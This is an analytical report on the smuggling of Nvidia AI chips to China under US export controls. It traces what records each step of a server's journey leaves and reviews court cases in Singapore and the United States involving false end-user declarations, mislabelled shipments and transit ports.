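# AI chip smuggling cases and how well chip shipments can be traced from outside

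## What the chip controls cover and who sees each step of a chip's journey

AI chip smuggling is the covert supply of advanced processors to buyers whom US export law bars from receiving them without a licence. Most of those buyers are in China. An AI chip (also called an accelerator or GPU) is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and B200. Customers usually buy the chips in servers, which commonly hold eight each, from makers such as Dell and Super Micro.

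The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022, but many have still arrived through Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Taiwan and other places. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and maintained that his company had complied with the controls. Whether anyone outside the trade can trace such a computer depends on what records each sale and shipment leaves and who may read them.

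### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send the highest-performance chips to China, and BIS refused those licences by default, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a briefing from C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit trade. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia reduced its chips' data-exchange speed, kept most of their arithmetic speed, and lawfully sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

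A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. The October 2023 rule uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance relative to their area.

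The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever in the world the chips are going, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this in guidance at the end of May 2026. An exporter therefore has to find out who owns the buyer, which is much harder than checking a delivery address.

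Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fall below the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that the H20 needed a licence too, which stopped sales. In July the administration changed course, and Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Between those months, Chinese distributors began offering the far stronger B200, which no one could lawfully export to China. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* bases this on contracts and filings. The timing is consistent with a switch from lawful to unlawful supply, but the B200 was also becoming available in quantity at that time.

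On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. On the same day, according to The Wire China, the Justice Department made public Operation Gatekeeper, its case against a US-based smuggling operation, in which one businessman had already pleaded guilty. BIS carried out the H200 decision in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, among them third-party testing in the United States and checks on the customer and remote users. The rule also caps exports at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*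 (2026) estimated that this cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s.

Far fewer chips went to China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, dates the first deliveries to August 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Institute for Progress puts the price for Chinese orders at about $27,000 per chip, so those sales amount to fewer than 90,000 chips. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

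This short-lived lawful channel complicates the search for smuggled chips. In 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was good evidence of a breach, but since August 2026 it may have been exported under a licence. The lawful chips should have left extensive records, because Nvidia routed them through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, as described in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But the tariff papers, test reports and licences are not public, so an outsider who sees an H200 in Shenzhen usually cannot tell whether it was smuggled.

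For most of this period the rules barely covered Southeast Asia. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. A company in Malaysia or Singapore without a Chinese parent could therefore buy AI chips without a US licence, so BIS had no application to examine before the chips were shipped.

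That changed on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Diversion means sending a controlled item to a place or user other than the one declared or authorised. (The January rule and the Institute for Progress also use "diverting" to mean taking chip supply away from American customers.) Companies with a US parent are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter files reports on the transactions.

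The same rule covers chips that never enter China. Chinese firms can rent computing power from foreign data centres over the internet, and a licence is now required when the exporter has "knowledge" that a data centre will provide them with a large amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, at one site or across linked sites. That equals about 760 H100 chips (15,800 TPP each), or 95 servers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to consumers are exempt. The law firm calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and not every foreign data centre with Chinese tenants is a smuggling case.

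Within days, Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times account carried in The Straits Times (*Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, 2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro did not immediately comment. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by a firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, adds that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that more bills are on their way through Congress. As of early December 2026, the rules for Southeast Asia are the strictest yet, but they are about two weeks old, and nearly every known case took place under the looser rules before them.

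### One server, from Nvidia to the data centre

A Malaysian company that orders a hundred servers with eight chips each will probably not buy them from Nvidia. Server makers mount the chips in machines with the ordinary processors, memory, cooling and network links they need to work. Many customers then buy through distributors, which buy in bulk, hold stock, give credit and deal with buyers too small for the manufacturer's own sales staff. The buyer may be a cloud company that rents the machines out, in which case the tenant who trains a model does not own the chips. The end user (the party who finally operates the chips) and the end use (the purpose they serve) can thus be three or four contracts away from Nvidia.

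Nvidia's sales figures show that a billing address is weak evidence of where chips went. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* pointed out that Singapore, a city with few end users, had come to account for nearly 18% of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia says in its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 that customers use Singapore as a central billing address, and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. If so, the 18% does not measure smuggling, but most of the goods billed to Singapore went somewhere the published figure does not identify.

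Each transfer of the hundred servers produces its own papers.

| Step | Main records | Who can ordinarily read them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to server maker | Order, invoice, serial number of each chip | Nvidia and the server maker |
| Server maker to distributor or buyer | Order, end-user statement, list of the chips in each server | Server maker and distributor; Nvidia in part |
| Licence, where the rules require one | Application with named end user and end use | BIS and the other US agencies that review it |
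| Freight forwarder to carrier | Packing list, air waybill, export declaration | Forwarder, carrier, customs of the exporting state |
| Arrival in the transit or destination state | Import entry; a second export declaration if the goods leave again | Customs of that state; the public sees monthly totals |
| Installation | Installation log, warranty and service records | Data centre operator; sometimes the server maker |
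| Arrival in China, if it happens | Import entry, purchase contract | Chinese customs and the buyer; the public sees totals and some state contracts |

Sellers rely mainly on the end-user statement, in which the buyer names the party who will operate the servers, gives the address and purpose, and promises not to pass the goods on. The seller compares the names with government blacklists and looks for warning signs, such as a company founded last month placing an order worth tens of millions of dollars. US export law counts awareness of a high probability that something is true as "knowledge", so a seller cannot avoid liability simply by ignoring such signs. Still, the seller is judging a document that the buyer wrote. C4ADS notes that BIS rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and finds gaps in how the government enforces this for intermediaries.

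The freight forwarder, a company that books transport and often files the customs papers, usually knows the goods only from the documents it receives. Its declaration lists a value, a weight, a recipient and a code from the international tariff schedule. Nanos and colleagues point out that the code for servers also covers general-purpose machines outside the controls, so a customs officer cannot tell from the correct code alone that a shipment contains an eight-chip AI server.

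American customs may see none of the steps in a chip's journey. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, much of the server assembly is also done in Asia, and a machine can travel from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur without touching US soil. US law still applies, because the US claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, but Taiwan and Malaysia hold the customs records. BIS can demand records from the companies it regulates, but it has to ask other governments for theirs.

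In Malaysia, the servers may only change planes on their way elsewhere (transshipment), or an importer may clear them through customs and send them on later (re-export). Customs often treats transshipped goods more lightly because no duty is due, though since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for US AI chips leaving the country. If the servers go to the declared data centre, technicians install them in racks and log their serial numbers. Officials can compare that log with the machines during an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the user named in the paperwork. The check requires the host country's cooperation and shows the situation only on the day of the visit.

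The end of a smuggling route can be easier to see than the middle. Chinese law does not forbid buying or selling the chips that America restricts, as the Financial Times noted, so a Chinese buyer has less to hide than the exporter who supplied them. C4ADS found restricted Nvidia hardware in ordinary procurement documents of Chinese universities and research institutes. For a wider report in September 2026, C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Such sources rarely contain the serial number that would tie a machine in Beijing to a particular sale. If someone gave them that number, Nvidia and the server maker could trace the machine to its first buyer within minutes.

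### Five questions for every method of observation

People monitor this chain by reading buyers' declarations and customs papers, inspecting sites, comparing trade statistics, following the black market and, more recently, collecting signals from the chips. These methods can be compared by whether they detect diversion, how soon they detect it, how accurately they count the chips, whether they identify the end user, and whether they work when insiders lie.

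The detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that has come to public or official notice, is always an estimate, because nobody has a list of all the smuggled chips. False alarms also matter. A method that flags every new Malaysian cloud company will flag the smugglers among them, but it will be useless to an agency that can visit only a few sites a year.

Delay matters because chips become outdated quickly, with Nvidia releasing a new generation every year or two, and because servers run day and night once installed. A warning before the goods leave the exporting country can stop them. Two years later, the same information can still support a prosecution, but the buyer will have had two years of computing.

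Chip shipments are hard to count consistently because customs data come in dollars and kilograms, indictments in dollars or servers, and policy debates in computing capacity. Analysts express computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would supply the same capacity; a B200 counts for more than two. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the total of chips allegedly diverted or missing at almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Converting dollars into chips can go badly wrong if the type of server is unknown. A hundred million dollars of imported servers at $400,000 each is 250 machines and 2,000 AI chips, while the same sum at $10,000 each is 10,000 office servers and no AI chips. Mirror statistics, which compare two countries' separate records of the same trade to find gaps, can also mislead because the countries may be recording different things. Nanos and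 colleagues explain that China lists where goods were made, while Taiwan lists where it sent them.

Trade totals can cover billions of dollars without identifying anyone. The procurement documents that C4ADS read identify the purchasing institution and even the stated purpose of a project, but they revealed only 56 restricted chips in six and a half months. Governments need names to bring a case or refuse the next licence, and a ministry that wants to know whether the chips serve a hospital or an army needs them even more.

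Insiders who lie are the hardest test of tracing, since diversion nearly always requires someone in the chain to make a false statement. It therefore matters who controls the evidence. If the forwarder and the customs broker both copied the buyer's name from the buyer's own statement, its appearance on the order, the air waybill and the import entry amounts to a single claim by the buyer. A visit to the data centre adds new evidence, provided that the inspectors choose the racks and read the serial numbers themselves. Location verification, meaning technical or physical ways of confirming where a chip is after export, is meant to avoid relying on the buyer's word, and its value depends on how hard it is for someone with physical access to the server to fake the result.

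## False buyers and false end-user declarations

Prosecutors in Singapore and the United States allege that several buyers of AI servers lied in the end-user statements that sellers rely on. A seller who detects such a lie can refuse the order before any chips ship.

### How a seller checks a buyer

A seller can check a buyer against government blacklists and look it up in a company register, which usually gives its founding date and directors. A large listed company also has audited accounts and years of press coverage. A small private company in Bangkok or Singapore may have neither, so the seller has to ask the buyer who its customers are, how much it earns and which data centre will house the servers.

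The buyer then signs a statement. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, which concerns three men accused of buying for China through Thai companies, describes two such statements. In an "Advanced Computing Certification", the buyer certified that the servers were not destined for China or any other country under heightened export requirements. In an "End User Certification", the buyer named a Thai company as the end user. The server maker's compliance staff can then review the order, and the chip manufacturer can conduct its own review and try to verify the end user directly.

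Messages that investigators obtained in the same case show why asking a buyer for more documents is a weak check. In June 2023 one of the accused, Matthew Kelly, asked another, Tommy Shad English, for more details about his company, customers and revenue. Kelly pointed out that CDW, a large American reseller, had a nice website and public earnings reports. "I'm not breaking my back," English replied. "I fake these weeks ago." If the prosecutors' reading is right, a seller who had asked for more documents would have received more forged ones.

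The seller also has a commercial reason to accept the buyer's declaration, since a single order can be worth more than $100 million. Its own people may be part of the scheme, as the US Department of Justice alleges in a case against a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men.

### The Aperia case in Singapore

Singapore's prosecution began with an anonymous tip. On 3 March 2025, K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, told reporters that the tip had not come from the United States or any other government (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). American officials were then looking into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore and other countries. Shanmugam said Singapore's investigation was independent of theirs.

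On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations, seized records and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of the Singapore company Aperia International, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. The third, a Chinese national named Li Ming, had dealt with a server supplier on behalf of another company, Luxuriate Your Life. Shanmugam said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to Singapore companies and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia.

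Prosecutors accuse Wei and Woon of falsely telling Dell that Aperia International would be the end user. In March they added a charge over Super Micro, alleging a false promise not to transfer the goods to anyone unauthorised, according to charge sheets quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (2025). Li's first charge sheet, quoted in The Star's *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025), accused him of falsely naming Luxuriate Your Life as the end user.

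More than a year later, on 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, with joining the conspiracy against Dell (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). In July they added charges involving a third supplier, Asus, and charged four companies. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) dates the Aperia statements from November 2023 to February 2025, the month of the raids. On that account, the false statements continued for some fifteen months despite screening at three large server makers.

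| Accused | Role | Charges by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 of abetting other offences |
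| Aperia International | Buyer | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Buyer | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Buyer | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of two companies that bought from Aperia International | 41 related to money laundering |

The charges against Li show that a company register may not reveal who controls a company. Police say he controlled Luxuriate Your Life but told Super Micro in November 2023 that he was an employee. He allegedly also said that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. Even if that had been true, Super Micro would still have needed to ask who the lessees were. One of the abetment charges concerns the director of a different company, who allegedly failed to exercise reasonable diligence. A register lists such directors but doesn't show who gives them instructions.

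Police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The South China Morning Post's *Singapore seizes US$42.4 million bungalow linked to Nvidia chip fraud* (2026) gives these amounts as US$42.4 million and US$770,000. Prosecutors allege that Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into the bungalow, which he bought between July and October 2024, while the alleged false statements were still being made.

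The November 2026 charges concern what happened to the servers after Aperia International obtained them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi Bingzhe was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Prosecutors accuse him of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, not of deceiving the server makers, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). They allege that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud and that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe so. Both companies also face charges.

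These sales would contradict a statement that Aperia International was the end user. But they took place between private companies, and if the machines did not cross a border at that point, customs had no form to check. The evidence would be in invoices and bank statements, which police can seize but a server maker ordinarily never sees. A few statements can also cover many servers. Aperia International faces five fraud counts, and if those cover all 917 servers, each count covers more than 180 on average.

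These are all still allegations. The first four accused had not entered pleas by 1 July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that Wei and the three Aperia companies will contest every charge. Their lawyers asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said the transactions had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. The US rules did change repeatedly in this period, which may be relevant to what the accused thought the suppliers were asking, but is less relevant to the factual question of whether Aperia meant to keep the servers.

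### Why Singapore charged fraud

Singapore expects companies to take other countries' export controls into account, but Shanmugam said that it can enforce only its own laws. Its prosecutors relied instead on section 424B of the Penal Code, which punishes fraud by false representation with up to 20 years in prison. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also applies abroad. It covers "export, reexport, and in-country transfer", as quoted in an affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, and in-country transfer means that an item changes hands inside a foreign country.

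Shanmugam explained fraud as a false statement that induces someone to do something they otherwise would not have done. On this theory, the server makers are victims even if they received the full price, because they would have refused to sell the machines had they known the truth. He also suggested at first that someone had misled Singapore's agencies about the final destination in customs-related documents, and Singapore Customs opened an inquiry under two trade laws. The charges that the police described in July 2026 do not include any under those laws.

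Singapore can pursue a fraud charge even though it can trace only part of the servers' route. Prosecutors have to show that the buyer lied about who would use the servers, and the records of companies in Singapore may be enough for that. They do not have to trace the servers through Malaysia or prove that they reached China. A conviction would therefore still leave open which chips the servers contained and where they ended up, the two facts that matter most for US export controls.

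In March 2025, Shanmugam's assessment was only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips", and he did not know how many servers there were. According to the November 2026 charges, 917 servers went to Shi's companies. If each held eight chips, that would be 7,336 AI chips, but the published accounts of the charges do not give the models or the number of chips per server.

Shanmugam said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. He had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. Malaysia opened its own investigation, which Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* shows was still under way in November 2026. That headline calls the 917 servers "smuggled", which goes beyond the charges.

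### More than 1,000 servers for two Thai companies

The US Department of Justice has charged Kelly, English and Stanley Yi Zheng with conspiracy over orders that failed. It alleges that the three began conspiring around May 2023 to buy servers from a California hardware company in the names of Thai firms and send them to China. The charges were unproven when the department announced them on 25 March 2026.

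In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company, including 600 with a chip that needed a licence for China. He signed the certification about their destination. In January 2024 he transferred more than $20 million to the seller as part payment, before the compliance review was complete.

The review went wrong for the buyers when English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly on emails about it. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. It added that US companies could not sell to businesses with headquarters in China. The buyers' own carelessness thus produced the most telling warning sign in the case and gave the seller another reason to doubt English's signature.

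In early February the chip manufacturer, which the government does not name, tried in its own review to verify the end user in Thailand and failed. The purchase did not go through. Prosecutors do not explicitly say that the review stopped the order, but the sequence of events makes it likely that the two companies' doubts did. The manufacturer's check had an advantage over the certification because the manufacturer looked for the Thai user instead of relying on a description of one.

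Yet in April 2024 English allegedly returned to the same seller in the name of a second Thai company and asked for another 500 servers with controlled chips. This time he signed a statement naming that company as the end user. The order also failed, but the government's account gives no reason, so it is weak evidence that the manufacturer's checks work. It does suggest a gap in screening by company name, because a new company starts with a clean record and the seller has to notice that the same person is behind it.

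The two orders totaled 1,250 servers, 1,100 of them with controlled chips. As far as the charges show, none reached the accused through these orders. But a buyer rejected by one supplier can try another with the same papers. In March 2024, after the first order had stalled and two years before the arrests, Kelly drafted a message seeking partners to act as a "pass through" for customers in China. Zheng told him to remove any mention of China because it would attract the government's attention.

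### When the reseller makes the false statement

A manufacturer that sells through resellers depends on them to check their customers. In the case of Greg Lui, prosecutors allege that the reseller was the smuggler. Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a company near Los Angeles that supplies businesses with computer systems from several manufacturers. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026.

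Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money, all of which remain unproven. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers through EarthMade and sent them to China via Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permissible end users and destinations. An FBI official also alleged that Lui had sold to the Chinese government. The government did not identify the server maker, but Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that the servers contained controlled Nvidia components. Kovar sought comment from Lui and EarthMade but reached only a recorded message.

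Lui allegedly bought 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million and arranged their shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. At that price, about $280,000 per server, $300 million would buy more than 1,000. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. If true, this establishes where one shipment went, which Singapore could not do for hundreds of servers. However, the information came from a participant, and only after the servers were gone.

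An American reseller with a real business, such as EarthMade, would pass many of the checks that catch a new shell company abroad. But the payments it received looked strange. According to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally earn money by carrying other people's goods, so payments this large should have led someone to ask whose money it was. EarthMade's bank could see these transfers, but the manufacturer that sold to EarthMade would have seen only EarthMade's payments to it.

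### What a declaration can establish

An end-user declaration is good evidence of who made a claim, when, and to which supplier, which is useful even when the claim is false. Singapore could prosecute the false claim as an offence even though it had no ban of its own on the exports, and the chip manufacturer in the Thai case had a named user to look for. A declaration that names a specific company, site and purpose is more useful than a general promise to obey the law, because someone can check whether it is true.

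An end-user declaration is very poor evidence of where the servers will be a year later. Even an honest buyer can sign one and then go bankrupt, or get a better offer and resell. A reseller's signature adds little if the reseller is only repeating what the customer wrote.

It is also hard to judge from these cases how often screening works. The two failed Thai orders are public because they led to a prosecution, while a seller that quietly turns a buyer away usually leaves no public record. Successful lies are undercounted too, since the Aperia case came to light, as far as the authorities have said, through an anonymous informant rather than any of the three suppliers' checks. Sellers may also learn of a problem later than the government does. The US Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list only in June 2025,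 a month after investigators asked for sales records, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

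## Mislabelled shipments and transit ports

After a seller ships a server, the next official who could stop it is a customs officer, who usually decides from a form whether to open the crate. In three American cases, prosecutors say smugglers got chips through customs by giving false descriptions and listing addresses in countries to which the chips could be shipped without a licence.

### What a customs officer sees

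A customs declaration lists the value, weight and tariff code of the goods, a short description of them, and the consignee (the party due to receive them). An American export declaration also gives the item's export-control classification and either a licence number or a code for why no licence is needed. An officer can check whether the entries are consistent and whether a name is on a blacklist, but the form normally has no serial numbers to compare with Nvidia's sales records.

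Officers can open only a small share of the freight that passes through a large airport, and an AI server is hard to identify from the outside. It is a steel box in a carton, bigger and heavier than an office server but not unusual for data centre equipment. Many chips also travel on baseboards, the circuit boards that connect up to eight GPUs inside a server. An exporter can accurately label a baseboard "computer parts" without disclosing that it carries export-controlled chips.

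Price is a better clue to what a shipment contains, because few other computer parts cost as much as AI baseboards. In one of the American cases, a Texas company paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, or $180,000 each, according to The Wire China. A smuggler who disguises the goods therefore has a reason to understate their value too, and an officer who sees only the form cannot compare the stated value with what the buyer paid.

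The goods may land in a free zone, an area of a port or airport that the law treats as outside the country's customs territory for most duties. Companies can unload, store and repack goods there and fly them out again without paying import duty, so honest traders aren't taxed on goods that are only passing through. But, as with any transshipped cargo, customs has less reason to inspect the goods, and they may leave with new papers and a new sender. Officers at the next airport may see a shipment from Malaysia with no sign that it began in California.

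### ALX Solutions: 21 shipments to freight companies

Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025 with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China without a licence. Their company, ALX Solutions of El Monte, California, was founded shortly after the first chip controls took effect, and the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. The chips included the H100, according to court documents seen by the BBC (*Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*).

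According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, export records, business records and company websites showed that a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. These consignees made the paperwork suspicious, because such companies move other people's goods and have no obvious use for an H100. Lawful cargo often goes to a forwarder for delivery, so one such shipment proves little. A series of at least 21 is harder to explain, but an officer clearing a single crate would not see the pattern unless someone had combined the records.

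The companies that supposedly received the goods never paid for them. The money came from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Customs forms do not show who paid, but ALX's bank and, later, investigators could see the mismatch. Investigators also searched ALX's office and seized the defendants' phones, which the Department of Justice says contained messages about shipping controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

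The department also alleges that the December 2024 shipment carried a label that misstated the GPUs' regulatory status. For much of the route, though, an exporter could declare an H100 accurately and lie only about its final destination. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) says that in a Los Angeles case the papers for Malaysia and Singapore appeared valid when the goods left, because neither destination then required a licence.

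The number of chips ALX shipped is uncertain. Tech.az, a minor outlet, reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024, on orders that named customers in Singapore and Japan. At the $22,500 per chip that the Texas company paid for its baseboards, 200 chips would cost $4.5 million. If "tens of millions" is right, ALX must have shipped many more chips or other products as well. Geng and Yang did not enter pleas at their first court appearance, and the allegations in the complaint were unproven at that point.

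### Janford Realtor: a front company in Florida

A smuggler who buys through an American company can postpone the customs check, because a sale inside the United States needs no export declaration. Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li, Brian Raymond and Jing Chen did this through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal. Ho and Li owned and controlled the company. Raymond allegedly supplied Nvidia chips through his electronics company in Alabama. Chen was in Florida on a student visa.

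The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports in a conspiracy that ran from September 2023 to November 2025 and used Malaysia and Thailand as transit countries. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. If each of the ten machines held eight chips, agents stopped about 130 chips after 400 had gone through. The stopped chips were more powerful than the A100s, so the share of computing capacity that got through was smaller than the share of chips.

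The department does not explain how agents learned of the last two exports. A customs computer could flag a property company that ships data centre chips, provided that the company files under its own name and its line of business is on record. But prosecutors also allege fake contracts, which would have made the exports look plausible to an official who checked. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, so here too the bank records pointed more directly to the buyer than the shipping papers did.

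Police arrested the four in November 2025, ten months after the last completed export. They are charged with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The charges were unproven when the department announced them.

### Operation Gatekeeper: from Texas to a warehouse in New Jersey

The evidence in Operation Gatekeeper is firmer because the main buyer, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, as did his Texas company, Hao Global. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Court documents described in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* put the number at more than 7,000 chips.

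Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. He told its compliance staff that the first 60 baseboards, which could hold up to 480 H100s, were for a user in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier collected the goods in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The Wire China, which reconstructed the journey from court papers, found little sign that the shipment met any obstacles. Because the same courier carried the chips from New York to Hong Kong, its records should have included both flights.

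The next order was for 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips, priced at $55.6 million. This time Hsu told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. The two sides split the order into three lots, and the first, of 32 baseboards, was due for collection in February 2025. When Hsu tried to export the chips through Atlanta that month, BIS agents detained them. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to court papers quoted by CyberScoop. The errors may have prompted the inspection, or agents may have found them only after it began. If the errors prompted it, Atlanta is the best example in the American cases of customs papers helping agents catch a shipment.

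Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents suggests the company took part in the smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether Lenovo should have checked its customer more carefully.

After Atlanta, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York City. Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT company in Brooklyn, allegedly directed workers there through a group chat. The workers covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. Investigators found five instances of Nvidia chips going to these warehouses for relabelling. Prosecutors say the goods then went to Canada as "adapters", and probably on to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*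 (Dennis, 2026) gives the descriptions on Hao Global's shipments as "adapter modules" and "computer servers".

The stickers guarded against physical inspection, which a false declaration does not. An officer who opened a crate declared as adapters and saw Nvidia's name could have looked up the model in a minute. With the name and barcodes covered, the officer would have had to recognise the board by sight or peel off a sticker.

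A tip exposed the ring. In early May 2025 BIS agents learned that pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse. It is not clear who told them, though Grunewald says someone reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". Two days later an undercover agent visited and saw workers relabelling the chips, and agents quietly removed the goods. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. Someone linked to the Hong Kong buyer offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom if a team could inspect the chips first.

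Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran a data centre services company in Virginia, organised the team of inspectors. On 27 May, while investigators watched on surveillance cameras, the team opened the SANDKYAN boxes and compared the contents with photographs of boards that still had Nvidia's labels. The ransom arrived, and agents detained the goods the next day when three trucks came to collect them. Any customs service could use the inspectors' method if it had the photographs, the time and a reason to select that crate.

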